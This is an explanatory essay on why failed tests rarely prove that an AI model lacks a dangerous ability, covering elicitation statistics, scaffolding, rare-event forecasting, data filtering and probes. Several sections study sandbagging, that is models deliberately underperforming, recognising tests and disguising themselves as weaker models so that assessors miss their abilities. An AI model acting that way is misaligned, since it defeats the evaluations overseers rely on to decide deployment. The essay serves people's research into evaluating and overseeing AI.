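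Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), they looked for examples of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both were accidents, but they suggest that one bad change can do enormous damage if it gets through ordinary checks. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

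The reviewers also found the limits of the claim unclear. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by some DeepMind staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, how much harm counted as severe, or which observations would make the case invalid. This last omission matters because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the company has reasons to improve the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking.

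Safety engineers raise a more general objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They argue that many AI safety cases amount to a developer looking for problems just before release and not finding any. They point out that people trust aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout design and construction, and that tests are only part of the evidence. They want evidence from an AI system's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement.

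An argument that a model is unable to do something could include a reason to expect it to fail, such as the developer having removed dangerous material from the training data. That reason would also need testing. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material in the training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

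In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose another change, which is to link each claim in a safety case to continuing test results so that the case changes along with the system. They note that many organisations build products on another company's models, which that company may update without notice. A safety case can then describe a model that is no longer in use. Linking claims to continuing tests helps to catch abilities that the tests can detect, but it does not extend the tests to strategies that nobody has listed.

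### An argument for weak models

Clymer and colleagues, who helped develop inability arguments, did not expect them to last. They rated the argument strong for the confidence it can provide but weak for its usefulness as AI advances. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities as well. Developers would then have to rely on control, and later on evidence that a model can be trusted not to use its dangerous abilities.

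The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped to write the cyber template, expects the change to be gradual. Its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* calls the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. But as scores approach the danger level, small errors in the tests or in the level itself can reverse the conclusion, so confidence should fall before any score crosses that level.

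By November 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), safety tests of leading models commonly revealed high-risk abilities in cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge. Developers of such models need an argument other than inability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) relies on safeguards and estimates of how much help attackers could still get, though it warns that the figures used are highly uncertain. The AI Security Institute expects some claims of inability to remain even with safeguards. A developer whose safeguards stop people from misusing a model still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on its own initiative.

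## When failed attempts are evidence of inability

The more likely a test is to reveal an ability if a model has it, the more strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks it. Someone who opens a fridge and sees no milk can be fairly sure that there is none, because they would almost certainly have noticed it. They would learn very little from seeing no milk through a supermarket's front window, because the store could easily have milk that isn't visible from there.

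Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a failed test should lower the probability that a model has an ability. Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model can write a certain kind of exploit, and their test finds the ability in 80% of the models that have it. Suppose also that a model without the ability never passes, which is reasonable if somebody checks each success by running the exploit. Out of 100 such models, 30 have the ability, and the test finds it in 24 of them and misses it in 6. The other 70 all fail, so the probability that a model has the ability after a failure is 6 out of 76, or about 8%. If the test finds the ability only half the time, it misses 15 of the 30, and the probability after a failure is 15 out of 85, or about 18%.

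In general, if the probability before the test is p and the test finds a present ability with probability d, the probability after a failure is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

To get from 30% to below one in a thousand with one failed test, d would have to be about 99.8%.

Several weaker tests can together provide as much evidence as one stronger test if they miss the ability for unrelated reasons. A second test that also detects the ability in 80% of the cases where it is present would lower the probability that the model has it from 8% to about 1.7%. But if the first test missed the ability because the assessors gave the model no debugger, and they don't provide one in the second test either, the probability stays at about 8%.

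The 80% in this example is invented, and for most real tests nobody knows the figure. A model that succeeds only occasionally may fail every attempt through bad luck. It may also fail because the assessors used a poor method, or because it was holding back.

### How many failures are enough

More attempts reduce the role of luck. If a method succeeds with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when s is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is smaller when s is higher. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the success rate.

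The table shows what this limit means for an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts. For five failures, it uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
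| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 585,000 | 0.0005% | 5% |

Even 300 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of 1%. If an attacker will make 10,000 attempts, testing the model 10,000 times is not enough. For the attacker to have at most a 5% chance of any success, the model's success rate must be below about one in 195,000, and showing that takes about 585,000 failures in a row.

Nobody tests hard tasks on this scale. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models made five attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At that budget, 585,000 attempts at one challenge could use 29 trillion tokens. Developers who want to show that a model is extremely reliable have the same problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in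 *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that estimating a very small failure rate precisely takes a prohibitive number of runs.

Assessors could pool the failures from different tasks. If a model failed all five attempts at all 71 challenges, that would be 355 failures, and the upper limit on its success rate would be about 0.8%. But this limit applies to the average over the challenges. The model might still succeed 45% of the time at one of them, which may be enough for an attacker.

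The calculation also assumes that real attackers face targets similar to those in the tests, use the same method, and gain nothing from one attempt that helps with the next. In practice, attackers read error messages and change their approach, and a bound on one method's success rate does not apply to any other method.

### Forecasting successes too rare to see

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rate of a rare event from fewer samples. Most of this work concerns how often a model complies with a harmful request that it normally refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 such requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

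A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and one that does so once in a billion will usually both look safe after a single try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They convert the probabilities to a scale on which the highest ones should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They then fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

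Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. But a test can miss rare failures even when its prompts come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that gets past a model's refusals and accounts for one in every hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecast from ordinary prompts can be accurate.

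They also found such errors in practice. On toxic prompts from real users, the method underestimated the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models they tried. They propose training the model until its worst behaviour is easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. This may help a developer, but it does not help an outside assessor who has to judge a finished model.

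A second approach, importance sampling, uses an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour more often. The researchers collect answers from the altered model and weight each one to correct for the change. For instance, if the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with the original model, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

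The estimate can be far off if the altered model rarely shows the behaviour in the way the original would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that a few answers can then receive very large weights. *Predicting rare LLM failures* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses a series of mixtures of the original model and a less safe version, measures how often each mixture complies, and extends the trend back to the original. On one small model, this took up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling.

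A comment on their post describes how under-coverage could affect this method too. Suppose the original model calls its user a numbskull once in a million conversations and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the less safe version says "numbskull" all the time and "buffoon" almost never. The trend would track "numbskull" and miss the more common "buffoon", making the estimate about eleven times too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting their effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

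These methods are of limited use for claims of inability. A model that explains how to build a bomb once in 10,000 tries has the knowledge, so the experiments mainly measure its willingness. To apply importance sampling to an ability, researchers would need an altered version of the model that performs the task fairly often. But making such a version within the agreed limits on extra training would already refute the claim that the model cannot do the task.

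In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict what share of a set of problems, including in mathematics and programming, a model would solve with many more attempts. They give the model a limited number of attempts at each problem, with more at those that seem hardest, and use the results to estimate how success rates vary across the set. This predicted results at large numbers of attempts better than earlier methods did. However, the method assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so it can estimate how rare success is but cannot show that a model is unable to solve a problem. It also excludes models that learn from their failed attempts.

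### The same model with better tools

A poor method can hide an ability however many times assessors repeat it. One example is *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests that Meta published in April 2024. In one group of tests, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data into a block of memory than fits there. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with only the input that would exploit it. It had no tools and no space to reason. A full solution scored 1 and a partial one scored less. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to make much difference to attack or defence.

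Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested the same model with a scaffold called Naptime. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and it checked the model's solutions automatically. The model's average score rose to 0.71 with one try per problem and to 1.00 with ten.

Extra tries without the scaffold achieved much less. With the original prompt and 20 tries, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20, and all its solutions were partial. Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at around 0.50 however many tries it had. If they were right, assessors could have repeated the original test hundreds of thousands of times without seeing a full solution. The 3/n rule would then have put a tiny upper limit on the success rate of a model that, with the scaffold, could solve every problem in the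 set within ten tries.

Small changes to the instructions mattered too. With Naptime and 20 tries, Google's smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on the original prompt, which did not mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. After Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit one, it scored up to 0.72.

The gain was smaller and less clear in a second group of tests, which involved crashing a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but some of this came from an unintended shortcut in the problems. With the shortcut removed, the score was 0.55. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models had to improve substantially before they could help security researchers in their daily work. Meta's test badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's skill at these exercises, but its conclusion about the real world may still have been right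 at the time.

The amount of computing assessors allow per attempt can have a similar effect in newer models. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual, let them summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and allowed them to submit more than one answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points. The gains differed widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test for which assessors already allow up to about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

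On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so these results do not show the most that any of them could do. A low limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a network, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

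The choice of token budget also affects forecasts of how long a safety margin will last. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that the length of hacking task leading models can handle doubles every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, but appears to double only every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. A developer who tests with the smaller budget could therefore underestimate what a model can do today and how quickly its successor will become dangerous.

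A score that stops rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit, but only for the method in use. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit several answers to questions in Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 9.3 points if the model was not told whether each answer was right, and by 25.2 points if it was. Attackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an exploit has worked. A test without feedback may therefore understate what the model could do for them.

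*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks, better elicitation made more difference than a newer version of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, because outsiders with better tools may get better results from the same model. To argue inability, a developer needs an upper bound, so it must also give a reason to believe that nobody relevant could do much better than the assessors did.

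### Who or what the assessors stand in for

The reason failed attempts can be evidence of inability depends on whose performance the assessors are trying to match. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to stand in for human adversaries, who may prompt the model, build tools for it or retrain it. The other is to stand in for the model as it may behave in deployment, where real inputs might bring out dangerous behaviour that the tests did not.

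When assessors stand in for people, the argument depends on comparing the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model and be more skilled than each of them. The red team can also read new techniques that others publish. This argument is fairly easy to assess, but it weakens as the adversary grows, and no team can stand in for everyone who might work on a model with public weights.

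Standing in for the model is harder for assessors, because the model might perform worse in tests than in deployment. One method is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer first lists reasons why a model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating people even where it could do better, or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Training the model to be helpful should remove any of these causes that also affect its performance during that training. For example, an aversion to harm will probably disappear if the training includes some dangerous tasks.

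The method is weakest against a model that sandbags only on the few tests that matter most, since ordinary training gives little opportunity to correct this. The developer then has to argue separately that such behaviour is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model is not capable of working out such a strategy, its scores are in line with those of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Scores are less informative for unfamiliar skills, where nobody knows what level to expect. It has also become harder to argue that a model could not work out the strategy as models have improved. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, write that leading models already have many of the abilities that sandbagging requires, including some awareness of when they are being tested.

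The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, using some examples for training and others for the test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the model and so can expose an ability that prompting, or any other test of the unchanged model, would miss. The method works only if a model that underperforms on the test examples also underperforms on the training examples, the training penalises this underperformance, and the penalty is enough to stop it. Redwood Research finds possible weaknesses at each of these steps.

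Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test group, the training may not correct this. Making the two groups more alike reduces this risk, but then the training may teach the model a new skill. Redwood Research notes that developers could probably train even GPT-2 to behave harmfully whenever a certain date appears in its prompt, so success after such training would not show much about the original model.

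To penalise underperformance, people have to recognise good work or demonstrate it. They can partly make up for a lack of skill by taking more time, such as a week on a task the model does in five minutes. But even good demonstrations may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse.

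Even with a suitable penalty, training may not remove rare underperformance, because it has little effect on the average result in training. This matters if succeeding even once at any of a large number of tasks would be dangerous. Training may also fail to bring out some abilities. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that can keep learning from experience for a month, but whose developer has no effective way to train it over such a long period.

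### Testing the elicitation

Developers can test an elicitation method by trying it on models with a known hidden ability. Researchers train a model to underperform in certain conditions, confirm that it can still do the task in others, and see whether the method brings out the full ability. In principle, these trials could show how often a test finds an ability that is there, which is the figure missing from the Bayesian calculation.

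Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, reported the results of such an exercise in December 2025. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named one of the underperforming ones as the only model that should be deployed. The team was then given another 80 person-hours and allowed to retrain the models, after which it classified two of the five correctly.

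Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing underperformance instead of detecting it. Developers can do this by training each model on the same kind of task as the test. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, while training on other tasks was unreliable. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a better score does not prove that a model had been holding back. But this hardly matters for a claim of inability, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do the task, whatever the reason for its earlier failure.

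This kind of training requires correct demonstrations, which people may be unable to provide when the model is better at the task than they are. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a study by researchers from Redwood Research, Anthropic, the University of Oxford and the MATS training programme that used weaker AI models as supervisors. They first trained a deliberately underperforming model to imitate a weaker model's answers, then used reinforcement learning. Together, the two steps recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model either learned to give convincing wrong answers or never tried correct ones.

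The result depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When the researchers gave it a way to tell them apart and used their weakest supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Assessors therefore need training that the model can't distinguish from deployment, which is hard to achieve if leading models are good at recognising tests.

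In both studies, researchers created the underperformance on purpose. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist the training more strongly, although Taylor and colleagues note that it might also be easier to catch if it has to reason about what it is doing. Redwood Research points out that researchers can check whether a method recovers an ability only if they have already seen that ability at full strength, so these tests are least informative about skills that nobody has observed.

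These methods have also been tested on few models. In AISI's main exercise, training on the test task worked on both underperforming models. Even if these were two independent cases, that result is consistent, at the 95% level, with a method that works only 22% of the time. If a model is initially thought to have a 30% chance of having an ability, and such a method fails to find it, the chance only falls to 25%. To show at the same level that a method works at least 99% of the time, researchers would have to succeed on about 300 models with hidden abilities, without a single failure.

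## What tests of behaviour cannot show, and what other evidence adds

Even more thorough testing may never prove that a model cannot do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can set a lower bound on its abilities but never an upper one, because assessors have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. A new scaffold or more training may turn a failure into a success, as the Naptime scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo.

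A model can also gain skills during use through in-context learning, in which it learns from the text in its prompt without any change to its weights. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn enough while attempting the task to complete them all. Assessors also test only for abilities they have thought of. For example, a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify biological threats that human experts have missed.

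The thesis is hard to dispute if it is only about proof, but it goes too far when applied to evidence. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. It would be strong evidence if the test nearly always detected the ability in models that had it, but nobody knows how close real tests come to this.

Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception for misuse, where the only abilities that matter are those that people can draw out. In the earlier notation, E then contains only the attackers' methods, and assessors who are better than every attacker at drawing out abilities can set an upper limit on what attackers will achieve. Some of the assessors' advantage comes from access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, so that advantage shrinks if somebody steals the weights. They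 add that states may have little reason to draw out abilities that their own experts already have, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper or allows many more of them.

The exception does not cover a model that acts by itself, because it may use abilities that nobody managed to draw out. Fine-tuning cannot fully solve this problem, because it needs examples to train on, and nobody has examples of attacks that humans have not yet invented.

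### What the examiner cannot see

Barnett and Thiergart focus mainly on how hard assessors try to draw out an ability. Ahmed Mahran's theory in *What Lies Beyond Perception* is about how well the assessors can tell things apart. Mahran describes each agent (a person or a model) by its partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups. The agent can distinguish inputs in different groups but not inputs in the same group. One agent is sharper than another if it draws every distinction the other draws and at least one more.

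Mahran's own example uses 20 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The examiner sends a solution, and the examinee has to send back one that looks the same to the examiner. If the examiner reads only the final answers, any solution with the same final answer passes. In the table, an examinee that cannot see the reasoning, or pretends that it cannot, always sends back a solution with valid reasoning.

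| Examinee | Examiner reads only the answers | Examiner also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads answers and reasoning, and tries to pass | Passes | Passes |
| Reads answers and reasoning, but hides that it reads the reasoning | Passes | Fails on all ten flawed solutions |
| Reads only the answers | Passes | Fails on all ten flawed solutions |
| Reads only the answers, and mistakes every 8 for a 3 | Fails on the 3s, the 8s or both | Fails on these and on other flawed solutions |

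An examiner who reads only the answers cannot tell which of the three successful examinees also read the reasoning. The examinee that mistakes 8 for 3 cannot hide its weakness, because it sends the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and a solution ending in 8, and no single reply matches both. If the examiner also reads the reasoning, a willing examinee can prove that it reads the reasoning too. But the examinee that has this skill and hides it still gives the same replies as the one that lacks it.

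In the general proof, P_A(s) is what examiner A perceives when shown input s, and P_B(s) is what examinee B perceives. If B can distinguish any two inputs that A can, then what B perceives determines what A perceives, so there is a function h with P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)). B can apply h and then reply as an agent with A's perception would. But if B perceives s₁ and s₂ as the same, it gives the same reply to both. If no reply is acceptable for both, B fails at least one of them.

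By the same reasoning, B can copy any agent C if B draws every distinction that C draws. If the copy is exact, no behavioural test can distinguish B from C. Mahran concludes that any safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model cannot do something must assume that the model cooperates.

These results assume that the examinee always gives the same reply to the same input and remembers nothing between tests. If it replies at random instead, it has at most a one in four chance of passing on both of two inputs that it confuses. Testing each input five times cuts that to less than one in a thousand. Exposing a weakness requires the examiner to try both confused inputs, and nobody can try every input to a real model. The result about passing tests covers only tests that the examiner can grade, meaning those where the examiner can tell apart any two inputs that call for different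 replies.

The theory is also about discrimination, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that only copies its input passes every test of this kind, which Mahran calls an echo test, but cannot solve any mathematics problem.

### What the theorem means for real models

The theorem proves that a perfect disguise exists, but not that a real model could work it out or would use it. To imitate a weaker model exactly, the stronger one would have to predict the weaker one's answer to every question, including its mistakes. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, so it gives an assessor who thinks there is an 8% chance that a model has an ability no reason to change that estimate.

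The main conclusion hardly needs a theorem either, since a model that can write a working exploit can also write a broken one. The theory is more useful for deciding what to improve. Harder questions and better scaffolds affect what the model produces, but they do not help assessors recognise good work. If assessors cannot tell a workable laboratory plan from one with a subtle error, a model that can write workable plans will look no better to them than a model that cannot. This is less of a problem for exploits, because assessors can run them to see whether they work.

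The model's cooperation also matters less for some kinds of misuse. If a model hides an ability from everyone who prompts it, attackers who can only prompt it cannot use that ability either. The hidden ability is a danger if the model behaves differently with attackers than with assessors, or if an attacker can retrain the model.

Assessors can also retrain the model, and the theorem covers only an unchanged model. Another way to change it is to add random noise to its weights, as Tice and colleagues did in a 2025 experiment that Mahran discusses. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when the researchers instructed models to underperform, adding noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. If a score does not rise, the model may still have been underperforming, because the noise may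 have destroyed a fragile skill first.

### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Some evidence that a model cannot do something comes from sources other than failed tests. Ideally, this evidence would be a certificate, which is a short piece of evidence that settles a claim once a judge has checked it. A witness serves as a certificate for a claim of ability.

One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from all the data. For another, a filter took out every document that contained two or more terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final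 stage.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge of biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% right on the existing question set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a stricter format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

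When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, the models also resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text taught the models none of this biology, yet the models with suppressed knowledge quickly got better at questions about it, so they must have retained knowledge that earlier tests had missed. The filtered models did not improve after the same fine-tuning.

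But this resistance is cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing. They trained models on protein sequences and found that removing virus proteins from the data reduced performance more in larger models than in smaller ones. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for $80 or less, even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

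Suitable training material may be harder to get than computing power. The documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder still to assemble. However, a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers note that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

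A model can also learn things that its training data seems to lack. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, this hurt performance on medical text as much as dividing the training compute by more than 7,000. Removing whole documents hurt it only as much as dividing the compute by about 30. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

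For hacking, the answer seems to be largely yes. In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced these skills to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. To succeed, the model had to make the software run code that the model chose.

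*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained after the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so cuts to the later training could not undo what K3 had already learned. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing public weights that go beyond the most capable hacking models. It did not claim that the model was unable to hack.

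The difference from biology makes sense because facts about particular pathogens come from a fairly small set of documents, whereas writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of programs as ordinary coding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrower behaviours.

A judge could check part of an argument that a model lacks an ability because its training data was filtered. "No document in this collection contains two terms from this list" is a universal negative, but a computer can check it by searching the whole collection, which is finite. The judge would also need evidence that the developer trained the model only on that collection. Even then, the argument would not prove inability, because no known theory lets the judge infer a limit on a model's abilities from the contents of its training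 data.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activity, without relying on its answers. They often use a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular kind of information from that activity.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tried this on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from its training data. When the researchers used the model in the normal way to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect. Earlier work had treated such poor results as evidence that Evo 2 had learned little about these viruses. But a probe trained on 5,600 measured mutations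 could predict the effects from Evo 2's internal activity about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

The experiment shows that Evo 2 still contained useful information despite the filter. The probe also learned from the measurements, so Evo 2 might not have been able to make the predictions by itself. Anyone with the weights and the data can repeat the experiment.

A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. Mahran proves that a model may still distinguish two inputs that give the same probe reading, unless the probe preserves every difference in the internal activity it reads. A better probe might also succeed where the first one failed. To certify that a model cannot do something, a judge would need a proof covering every way the model could use what is in its weights, and no theory yet provides one.

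Internal evidence can still make it harder for a model to hide an ability. Mahran shows that a model which controls one source of evidence, such as its answers, can hide only what all the other sources miss. This holds if assessors check the sources against each other and the model cannot influence the others. For example, if a model reports that it found no flaw in a program, but a log it cannot edit records it running a working exploit, assessors can tell that the report is false. Asking the model to explain its answer adds much less, because the model also writes the explanation. None of these checks can reveal an ability that the model never used during the test.

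### Weaker models and past trends

A developer can also argue that its model is weaker than another model that is safe, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3. Government tests of Kimi K3 illustrate such a comparison. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32, on average, in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. According to TechInformed, K3 also failed all 41 tasks that involved exploiting V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, while the best models completed 20 on average.

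These results are good evidence that K3, as Moonshot released it, was the weaker attacker, but they reveal little about what the same weights could do after more training. Later in the year, further training by Moonshot raised the score on the company's own exploit test from 33.3% to 81%, even with the security material removed. Few attackers could afford that much training, and it may count as creating a new ability instead of drawing out one the model already had. But K3's weights were public, so a claim of inability that covered developers with Moonshot's resources would have been false.

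A model with a lower overall score is also not necessarily weaker at everything. In Mahran's terms, two agents can each draw distinctions that the other misses, which Mahran expects to be common among agents with different designs. A model that fails at most attacks might still manage one that a generally stronger model cannot.

A trend of zero scores also does not show how close models are to their first success. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Leading closed models had their first successes within a few months, and Kimi K3 followed later in 2026.

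Easier tasks can give earlier warning of a dangerous ability if models learn them first. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can count on this, because a single advance might produce the early signs and the dangerous ability at once. A judge can rerun the tests and check the calculations behind a trend, but the claim that it will continue is still a forecast.

### When every method needs the same thing

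The most promising way to prove that a model cannot do a task is indirectly, by showing that it lacks something every method of doing the task needs.

If a computer generates a secret of 128 random bits and gives a model no information about it, the model has at most an n/2¹²⁸ chance of finding the secret in n guesses, however capable it is. A judge can confirm this without testing the model. But the argument fails if the model has another source of information about the secret. HAWK's secret keys were also far too numerous to guess, but the public key contained information about the secret one, and Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to use it.

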